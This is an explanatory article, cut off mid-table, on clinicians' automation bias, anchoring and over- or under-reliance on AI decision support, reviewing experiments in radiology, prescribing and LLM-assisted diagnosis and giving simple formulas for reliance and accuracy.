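# Clinician over-reliance on AI decision support, and whether what-if and trajectory tools help

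## What are automation bias and anchoring, and how is reliance on AI measured?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a suggested treatment. Some kinds are decades old, such as the program in an electrocardiogram (ECG) machine that prints an interpretation above the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Newer products use machine learning or large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In most uses a clinician still makes the final decision, so the effect on the patient depends on what the clinician does with the advice.

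Suppose a doctor in an emergency department sees a 70-year-old woman with palpitations. The ECG machine prints "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke and that doctors often treat with blood thinners. The trace in fact shows a normal rhythm with a few extra beats. The busy doctor glances at it, sees an irregularity that fits the printed diagnosis, and prescribes a blood thinner, which puts the woman at risk of bleeding without helping her. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on large language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation about a quarter of the time, and unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10%.

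The simplest form of advice is a recommendation, such as the printed diagnosis, which names a diagnosis or an action for the clinician to accept or reject. A risk forecast gives the probability that a patient will have a particular outcome within a set time, such as a 12% chance of a stroke within five years. An explanation gives reasons for an output, such as the parts of the trace that most influenced it. A trajectory display plots how the patient's risk or condition is likely to change over time. A what-if display recalculates the prediction when the clinician changes an input, such as a test result or a treatment. The doctor could use one to compare the woman's forecast with and without the blood thinner.

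Researchers developed most of the ideas below for recommendations, because an experimenter can score a recommendation as right or wrong. One patient's outcome usually can't show whether a risk forecast was accurate. If a patient with a 12% forecast risk of stroke has one, the forecast may still have been accurate.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without adequately checking it against other evidence. It can lead to an error of commission, in which the user acts on wrong advice, as the doctor did with the ECG. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the user misses something because the software did not flag it. For example, a radiologist may miss a tumour that the detection program did not mark, or a physician may overlook a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared.

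Omission errors overlap with complacency. In their review of the problem in health care, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe complacency as wrongly assuming that an automated system is running smoothly and so monitoring it too little. A clinician can be complacent without having read any bad advice.

Anchoring differs from automation bias, though the two often occur together. A judgement is anchored when it stays too close to the first value or answer the person saw. A colleague's referral letter can anchor a doctor, and so can the doctor's own first impression. AI output becomes an anchor when it arrives before the clinician has formed a view. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, a 2026 study from outside medicine, varied the percentage in an AI-detection report, 7% for some essays and 87% for others, on the reasoning that a precise-looking figure may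 fix a teacher's judgement before the teacher reads the essay closely. A risk score at the top of a patient's chart could work in the same way. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, applies both ideas to medicine. In what he calls uncalibrated reliance, the clinician is anchored by the AI's output and defers to the system in any disagreement. In calibrated reliance, the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one item of evidence and looks into any disagreement. Sánchez offers these as two ends of a scale, and nobody has shown that real clinicians fall into these two types.

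The term automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied people working with the computers that had begun to take over cockpit tasks such as planning routes and detecting faults. They and their colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights, and described automation bias errors as the result of using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot who makes this kind of error uses the cue as a mental shortcut instead of checking the instruments.

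Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested whether automation caused these errors or a tired or bored person would have made them anyway. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, followed their position on a map and watched a set of gauges. Each session included 100 events that required a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every mistake by glancing at the right part of the screen.

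On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. The aid raised average performance but caused errors that unaided students hardly ever made, and both effects also occur in medicine.

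Medical researchers took up the subject later. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on health care, found that most research reported better overall performance with decision support but often failed to recognise the new errors the software could introduce. Earlier medical studies had usually recorded such errors while investigating something else. In her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) pooled the four controlled health-care studies similar enough to combine and calculated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

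The counts behind that figure show why studies of reliance need a comparison group that doesn't see the wrong advice. Participants who saw it decided wrongly 54% of the time, while others decided wrongly on the same material 42% of the time without it. An experimenter who looked only at the first group would have attributed all its errors to the software, although most would probably have happened anyway.

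### The standard experiment

Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when a clinician follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. To measure any of these, the experimenter has to know the correct answer to each case, control when the advice is wrong, and find out what the clinician would have decided alone.

In Goddard's own study of prescribing, 26 general practitioners each read 20 written cases on a screen, half of medium difficulty and half hard. For each case, the doctor typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it. A simulated decision-support program then displayed its suggestion, and the doctor could keep the prescription or type a new one. The suggestion was right in 14 cases and wrong in six, in random order.

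This gives a before and an after for every decision, and the pairs have different meanings:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance: the advice displaced a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate acceptance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | Wrong | Unclear: the clinician was wrong already |

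Goddard regards switching from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's advice as the clearest measure of automation bias. This is because a simple count of how often doctors follow wrong advice includes those who had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, and so were not swayed by it.

In Goddard's experiment, accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. Doctors switched from wrong to right in 13.1% of cases and from right to wrong in 5.2%. The 5.2% is low partly because it is a share of all 520 decisions, and the advice was right in 70% of those. It amounts to about 27 decisions. If all of them came from the 156 cases with wrong advice, the rate in those cases was 17%. Only a doctor who started with the right answer could switch away from it, so if about half of the 156 started right, the rate among those was roughly a third. The same data can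 thus yield 5%, 17% or about a third, and anyone comparing studies has to check which denominator each one uses. The sample was also small, since Goddard had calculated that she needed 72 participants and recruited 26.

This design detects errors of commission far better than errors of omission, because the program always offers a suggestion. Detecting omissions requires a comparison like Skitka's, in which people with and without the aid face the same events that the aid does not flag. Asking doctors for an answer first may also change their behaviour, because they have committed to something before they see the advice. In vignette studies, clinicians judge written or simulated cases, so their decisions have no consequences for a patient. Goddard accepted that loss of realism because in a working surgery she could not have chosen when the software went wrong, and would have had to wait a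 long time for enough errors to count.

A deeper objection concerns the definition of appropriate reliance itself. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that a person can reasonably follow advice that turns out to be wrong. They define reliance only over cases in which the person and the AI disagree, as the probability that the final decision matches the AI's:

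reliance = Pr(final decision = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the person's own answer)

The appropriate level of reliance on the AI is the level an ideal decision-maker with the same information would choose. Anyone who relies on it more than that is over-relying, and anyone who relies on it less is under-relying.

An invented example shows how much Guo and colleagues' definition can differ from counting outcomes. A doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients, each of whom has one of two diseases. The AI is right about 60 of them and the doctor about the other 40, but nothing in the records indicates which are which. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, which gives 60 right answers, yet counting outcomes would classify the 40 wrong answers as over-reliance. A doctor who follows the AI in 60 cases picked at random gets only 52 right on average, and under-relies by Guo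 and colleagues' definition.

They therefore split the doctor's shortfall into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The other comes from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. The distinction matters because telling clinicians to be more sceptical changes how often they follow advice but does not by itself help them spot bad advice. Clinical experiments mostly use the outcome-based terms, because they are simple and need no model of an ideal doctor. Used this way, "over-reliance" describes what happened in a case and does not imply that the clinician was careless.

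### Trust and acceptance

It would be much cheaper to ask clinicians how far they trust a tool. The answers are a poor guide to what they do.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both trust and acceptance in a pilot study of 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant judged 21 short cases with AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated on seven-point scales how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. Wrong recommendations scored about 0.8 points lower than right ones, but participants still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They also failed to accept about one in six of the right ones. Participants did not first judge the cases without AI,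 so the study cannot show how many of the 374 acceptances reflect the AI's influence and how many the participant's own mistaken view. It does show that clinicians can trust wrong recommendations less on average and still accept them very often, so a questionnaire alone would have made these participants seem able to tell good advice from bad.

Similarly, the students in Skitka's study underrated the aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. They guessed that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People also don't always notice when advice has misled them. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 crossover trial in which nearly half of clinicians' errors with AI were linked to its misleading effect, although the clinicians denied in interviews that it had misled them.

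Acceptance is also ambiguous, because a clinician may accept advice out of deference or because they had already reached the same conclusion. After rejecting a wrong diagnosis, a clinician still has to find the right one, and an experiment that only lets them accept or reject advice cannot measure whether they would.

### From reliance to accuracy

Sánchez remarks that people seldom examine the assumption that a model's accuracy carries over to the clinician who uses it. A short formula shows why it need not. Let p be the share of cases that the AI gets right. Let r be the clinician's accuracy in those cases with the advice on view, and w the clinician's accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong. Then

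accuracy with AI = p·r + (1 − p)·w

Under-reliance pulls r down and over-reliance pulls w down. Take an invented clinician who is right in 75% of cases alone, in 90% when the AI gives right advice and in 45% when it gives wrong advice. With an AI that is right in 80% of cases, the result is 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 45% = 81%, a gain of six points. With an AI that is right in 60%, it is 72%, and the clinician would have done better without it. The break-even point, where the AI neither helps nor harms, lies at

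p = (unaided accuracy − w) / (r − w) = (75 − 45) / (90 − 45) = 67%

| AI alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 72% |
| 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 75% | 85.5% |

(All figures invented.)

In the last row, the clinician improves by more than ten points with the 90% AI but is still less accurate than the AI alone. In this example, the clinician and AI together beat either one alone only when the AI's accuracy is between 67% and about 82%, and never by more than about four points. Guo and colleagues call beating both "complementary performance", and it is the usual argument for keeping a human in the decision. Pairing a clinician with an AI does not guarantee it, however. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians using the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model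 alone.

The formula also helps in interpreting experiments where the AI errs far more often than a real product would. The recommendations were wrong in more than half of Choudhury and colleagues' cases and in 30% of Goddard's, so the overall accuracy figures are a poor guide to how clinicians would perform with a tool that errs in 5% of cases. An experiment's r and w can be combined with the real tool's p, but only if clinicians would behave the same way with a more reliable tool, and they may well not. Goddard's literature review suggests that people check a highly reliable system less, so w could fall as p rises. She set the error rate in her experiment at 30% partly because an aviation study had indicated that users of a less reliable aid become watchful enough to avoid the bias.

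The break-even of 67% also assumes that the unaided clinician is 75% accurate both in the cases the AI gets right and in those it gets wrong. In practice, the clinician and the AI may tend to err on the same cases. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases and fails mainly on hard ones, and the clinician alone would score 80% on the cases the AI gets right and 55% on the others. Unaided accuracy is still 75% overall, and with r and w as before, aided accuracy is still 81%. But wrong advice now lowers accuracy in the affected cases from 55% to 45%, rather than from 75% to 45%. This reduces overall accuracy by two points instead of six. If these accuracies held for other values of p, the break-even would drop to 50%.

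However, w would probably be lower on hard cases, because the clinician has less knowledge with which to check the advice. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues found that the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations was smaller on cases that participants thought difficult. If w fell from 45% to 30%, the aided figure would drop from 81% to 78%.

AI errors do more damage on cases that clinicians find easy. If the clinician alone would have scored 95% on the cases the AI gets wrong and 70% on the rest, the total again comes to 75% unaided and 81% aided, but wrong advice lowers overall accuracy by ten points. A remedy that restored the clinician's unaided accuracy on those cases would raise the aided figure from 81% to 91%, compared with only 83% when the AI's errors fall on hard cases. Overall accuracy with and without the AI is the same in both situations, so to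 tell them apart the experimenter needs the clinicians' unaided answers on the cases that the AI gets wrong.

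## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice or ignore right advice?

Sánchez considers a 2023 mammography study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that was presented as an AI system's output but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

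| Radiologists | Correct category, right suggestion | Correct category, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the suspicion. In a screening programme, that error would tend to send healthy women for further tests.

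Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 cases, far more often than Sánchez thinks likely with systems in clinical use. At that rate, the table implies an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced. If the system had erred in 5% of cases, the same behaviour would have given about 77% and 80%. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish trial of real screening in 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The Swedish researchers did not set out to measure reliance, so their result doesn't show how often a wrong output misled someone, only that any such losses were smaller than the gains.

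The table also doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have done alone, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Its figures correspond to r and w in the formula from the previous section, the accuracy with right and with wrong advice. Part of the gap between the two columns may exist because right advice raised accuracy, not because wrong advice lowered it.

### Comparisons with unaided reading

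Two smaller studies include readings done without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the vessels as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

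Very experienced readers look much safer here than in the mammography experiment. The two studies used different comparisons and different tasks, which may explain some of the contrast. Nine readers split across three levels of experience are also too few to show that experts are immune.

The other study concerns errors of omission. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the breast-screening programme of England's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged the mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong. Of the 60 cases, 14 were cancers it had missed and 14 were normal mammograms it had marked.

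According to AuntMinnie's news report on the results, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader working alone caught 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39% when using the AI. The lack of an AI mark seems to have reassured readers. But on normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers did better with it, at 39% correct compared with 21% without it.

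The AI round always came second, so the design can't fully separate the tool's influence from a general tendency to send fewer women for further tests in the second round. That tendency would produce both changes, more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking data offer some support for reduced vigilance, because readers fixated on the missed cancer cases slightly less often with the AI (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47). That difference is small compared with the loss of nearly half the detected cancers. Readers may also have dismissed things they had looked at.

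### Planted errors in a language model's advice

Checking a language model's diagnosis can take almost as much reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can check a region an AI has marked by looking at it again. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians with some training in AI would catch a language model's mistakes. The study recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

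Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each one. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the original recommendations. For the others, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

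Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These figures come from the preprint of the trial, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026.

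The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Physicians were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups consulted it. The loss among those who read a flawed recommendation may therefore have been even larger.

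As Sánchez points out, the trial can't show that training doesn't work, although some people take it as proof of that. Every participant had taken the course, so we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have lost 14 points or 30.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise the more basic objection that any wrong information misleads. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note may also reason worse afterwards, but nobody would call that automation bias. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed AI advice only with good AI advice, so their result combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. Both effects could also occur with a human adviser.

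Two more groups of physicians would be needed to settle this. One would work through the same cases without recommendations. If it scored as low as the group given flawed advice, the errors would mainly have deprived physicians of help. If it scored clearly higher, the errors would have made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. The other group would read the same flawed recommendations, attributed to an experienced colleague instead of ChatGPT. If its scores fell as much, physicians would be responding to advice in general rather than to AI in particular.

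Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already compared human and machine advisers, though without a group that received no advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant judged eight chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

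Wrong advice sharply lowered diagnostic accuracy in both professions, and labelling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it about as often. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, and suggests that the wish to agree with a plausible answer accounts for much of what researchers call automation bias, at least when physicians see the answer before making a diagnosis.

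The source of the advice may still matter in some settings. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study that used the same X-rays but gave only correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. A wrong diagnosis also harms the patient just as much if a colleague's mistake would have had the same effect. The objection matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If physicians are too ready to agree with any adviser, warning them about the faults of AI addresses only part of the problem.

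Gaube and colleagues also classified physicians by how they handled wrong advice. They called 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians "susceptible" because these participants gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians rejected all the wrong advice. However, each participant received wrong advice in only two cases, so chance could produce similar groups even if the physicians within each specialty were equally susceptible. The percentages imply that radiologists erred in about half of the cases with wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error in each case, a quarter would err both times and a quarter neither time, which is close to what the researchers found. A similar calculation for the other physicians predicts that 39% would err both times and 14% neither time. The experiment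 is therefore weak evidence that susceptibility is a stable trait, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it.

### When outcomes contradict the advice

In these experiments, nobody told the clinicians which advice had been wrong. In practice, clinicians sometimes find out, and might learn to discount a poor system. Choudhury and colleagues gave 68 nurses and physicians feedback after each of 21 cases. Participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and gained or lost ten points for their decision to accept or reject it.

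Participants still accepted half the wrong recommendations. Their trust fell by about 0.03 points per case on a seven-point scale, or roughly half a point over the session. This fall appeared in only one of the two sets of cases. The first four recommendations were correct by design, which may have created a good impression that later errors did little to change.

The reported 16.5% rate of rejecting right advice is uncertain because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. If all 50 were missing for right recommendations, participants rejected about 10% of the right recommendations they answered. If all 50 were missing for wrong recommendations, the rate of accepting wrong advice rises from 50% to about 54%.

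In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested learning from patients' outcomes more directly in two experiments. They recruited 223 physicians online and asked them to imagine treating an invented disease with a drug of unknown effectiveness. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as "highly sensitive" or "lowly sensitive" to the drug. The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well or equally badly in both groups.

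Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 with each label in random order. For each patient, the physician read the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The researchers defined the correct rating by a simple difference:

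effectiveness = recovery rate with the drug − recovery rate without it

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 for both the "highly sensitive" patients and the others. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 69.5 and 51.0 respectively. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was zero. Physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

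The treatment rates show how the label shaped the evidence each physician saw. The table gives the counts that an average physician could expect among the 30 patients with each label:

| Experiment and label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (drug works), "highly sensitive" | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 (drug works), "lowly sensitive" | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
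| 2 (drug useless), "highly sensitive" | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 (drug useless), "lowly sensitive" | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 |

(Calculated from the average treatment rates and the programmed recovery rates.)

In the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 14 of the others. The first group did better only because physicians treated more of them, so the false label led to about five fewer recoveries in the other group. A physician who noticed the difference could easily have taken it as confirmation of the label.

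In the second experiment, 21 of the 30 patients with each label recovered, but the physician saw about 16 recoveries after treatment among the "highly sensitive" patients and about 8 among the others. A physician who judged the drug by counting these recoveries would have thought it worked, and worked better in "highly sensitive" patients. The physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug did nothing, and only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

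With such small numbers, even a careful physician would occasionally be wrong. Because the scale stops at zero, chance errors can only raise the average rating. But for physicians who compared the two recovery rates correctly, chance would raise the average to only about eight points, far below 67.6.

The ratings hardly differed between the two experiments, although one drug raised the recovery rate by 50 points and the other had no effect. Both experiments used the same labels and the same 70% recovery rate among treated patients, which suggests that physicians based their ratings on the labels and that rate and gave little weight to the untreated patients. The comparison is informal because different physicians took part in each experiment. Vinas and colleagues also found that physicians who treated more patients in the "lowly sensitive" group rated the drug as more effective there, but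 they caution that this correlation doesn't prove that treating more patients caused the higher ratings.

The objection about wrong information applies here too, because no group saw the same labels from a human source. In an earlier version of the experiment, Vinas and her colleagues tested members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based and found the same pattern. The physicians also had no medical history to check the labels against. They were not told whether anyone had tested the AI, and many probably assumed it was sound. A clinician with patients' records would have more ways to notice a mistake, but real outcomes often arrive months later, if the clinician hears of them at all, and nobody arranges them for comparison.

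### Ignoring right advice

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) found considerable resistance to AI predictions among 372 Danish primary care physicians. Experiments with planted errors are good at revealing over-reliance, but they can give the impression that clinicians accept whatever a computer suggests. In the Danish study, physicians estimated the chance of a urinary tract infection in written cases, then received a diagnostic result and could revise their estimate. Some learned that the result was an AI prediction, and others that it came from a dipstick, a chemical strip these doctors routinely use to test urine. Both kinds of result were equally accurate.

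The physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to a dipstick test. If a positive dipstick would raise a doctor's estimate from 40% to 60%, for example, the same result from the AI would raise it only to about 52%. Around a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI. Their clinics used less technology in general, according to Danish administrative records, but their clinical practice and prescribing were similar to those of the physicians who used the AI.

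The two results carried the same information, so a physician who believed the stated accuracy should have responded to both the same way. The 41% figure alone doesn't show which response was closer to correct, because physicians may overreact to a familiar test. Scepticism also didn't make them more careful with the AI when they did use it. They treated positive and negative results as equally informative when they were not. When they saw the AI's result together with another that added nothing new, they counted the same evidence twice. Huang and colleagues calculate that these mistakes led to more antibiotic prescriptions with the AI.

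The label mattered in Denmark but hardly affected accuracy in the X-ray experiment of Gaube and colleagues, possibly because a dipstick is an established measurement, whereas a colleague's opinion is another judgement that can be wrong. The form of the response may also explain the difference, since a Danish physician could show doubt by moving an estimate a little less, while a physician choosing one diagnosis could only follow the advice or not.

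Under-reliance also occurs with images. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for abnormal tissue in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. AI guidance increased the number of correct choices, especially among non-experts, but examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of all cases. In 9% of the decisions they changed, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one even though the AI was right. Experienced examiners did this more often. The researchers suggest that experts may be averse to algorithms, but some of these switches could have happened without any advice, since people sometimes change their minds on a second look.

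The most striking example of physicians failing to benefit from good advice comes from a trial of GPT-4, though the cause remains unclear. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on complex cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was only two points higher with GPT-4, and the confidence interval for the adjusted difference ran from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain. GPT-4 alone scored far higher than either group.

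The physicians may never have seen the model's best answers. If they did see them and rejected them, this was under-reliance on a large scale. Someone who asks a chatbot a narrow question about a single symptom may get a worse answer than someone who enters the whole case. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians prompted the model poorly, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. As Sánchez notes, they tested none of these explanations. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the researchers provided ready-made recommendations, and physicians given the error-free set scored 84.9%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the cases and scoring differed. It would be worth testing ready-made answers against free prompting on the same cases.

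### Conditions that favour each error

Researchers have studied expertise more than any other condition. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and concluded that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI support than inexperienced ones, although the results were inconsistent. The studies described above fit this conclusion. Inexperienced readers of mammograms and brain scans were the easiest to mislead, and non-experts in the endoscopy study benefited most from correct advice.

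There are signs that expertise helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong, and doesn't only make them ignore the AI more often. Ignoring it more often would avoid some of its errors but also lose some of its help. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. The radiologists still followed much of the wrong advice.

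A small autism study gives the most extreme contrast. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians each judged four real children's records, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.7% of the time. The reported percentages fit only one set of counts, in which the software was wrong in ten decisions. Trainees made four of those decisions and got none right.

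How hard the advice is to check also matters. Gaube and colleagues found large effects of wrong advice on X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. On a mammogram, a reader can inspect and dismiss a false mark, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to prompt a closer look. Taib and colleagues found that readers using AI became less accurate on the cancers it had missed and more accurate on the normal mammograms it had wrongly marked. Sánchez suggests that open-ended diagnosis is riskier than detection for a similar reason, since clinicians who can't readily check a conclusion have little basis for accepting or rejecting it. That would make them more likely both to follow wrong advice and to ignore right advice, but nobody has tested this directly.

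Correct early advice probably encourages over-reliance, though none of these experiments varied how accurate the early advice was. Unfamiliarity seems to reduce reliance, as with the Danish physicians who trusted a dipstick more than an equally accurate AI. Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians' existing attitudes affect whether they accept advice. But in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of the classification predicted how far physicians followed the labels. Attitudes may matter more when clinicians can choose whether to consult the tool.

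Published studies show average benefit much better than they show when these errors occur. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies. Of these, 121 reported positive results, although the outcomes ranged from accuracy to user acceptance. Only 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied on users' own reports. Few studies examined whether clinicians' trust matched the accuracy of the advice. As the formula in the previous section implies, a positive average can hide many errors of either kind. The same people can also make both. Choudhury and colleagues' participants did, so making them more or less trusting overall would have reduced one error but increased the other.

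## Does it matter whether the clinician or the AI judges first?

In many of the experiments described so far, clinicians saw the AI's advice together with the case. A hospital could instead hide the advice until the clinician has recorded a judgment. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people think before they accept advice. If early advice anchors clinicians, judging first should reduce over-reliance. Results are mixed on whether judging first improves accuracy, partly because clinicians who have committed to an answer may also reject correct advice.

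### How early advice could anchor a clinician

Suppose a pathologist must estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The software shows 60%, but the true figure is 30%. The pathologist starts from 60%, notices many inflammatory cells and revises downwards, then stops at 45% because that figure looks plausible. Without the software, the same pathologist might have reached 35%.

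The first answer can also affect which evidence a clinician looks for. A pathologist checking whether 60% is right may look mainly at the areas dense with tumour cells. This matters even more for a diagnosis, because a doctor can't adjust partway from pneumonia to heart failure as they could with a percentage. A doctor who has just read "pneumonia" may ask about fever and cough, hear that the patient has both, and never check for swollen ankles.

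Clinicians may also follow wrong advice because they believe the AI is usually right. This deference doesn't depend on seeing the advice early. To separate it from anchoring, an experimenter can give two groups the same advice on the same cases, showing it to one group before they commit to an answer and to the other group after. The groups should follow the advice equally often if only deference is at work, but the group that sees it first should follow it more often if the advice also acts as an anchor.

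A difference between the groups still wouldn't prove anchoring, because clinicians who answer first have also worked through the case unaided and may be reluctant to contradict themselves. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a 2026 experiment with 240 trainee teachers, has the same limitation because it estimated the effect of the whole procedure, not of timing alone.

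Comparing how clinicians respond to right and wrong AI advice can at least show whether judging first helps them evaluate the advice or just makes them less open to AI advice in general.

### Experiments that compare the two orders

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and added a red flag to scores of at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own findings first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

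| | AI first | Radiologist first |
|---|---|---|
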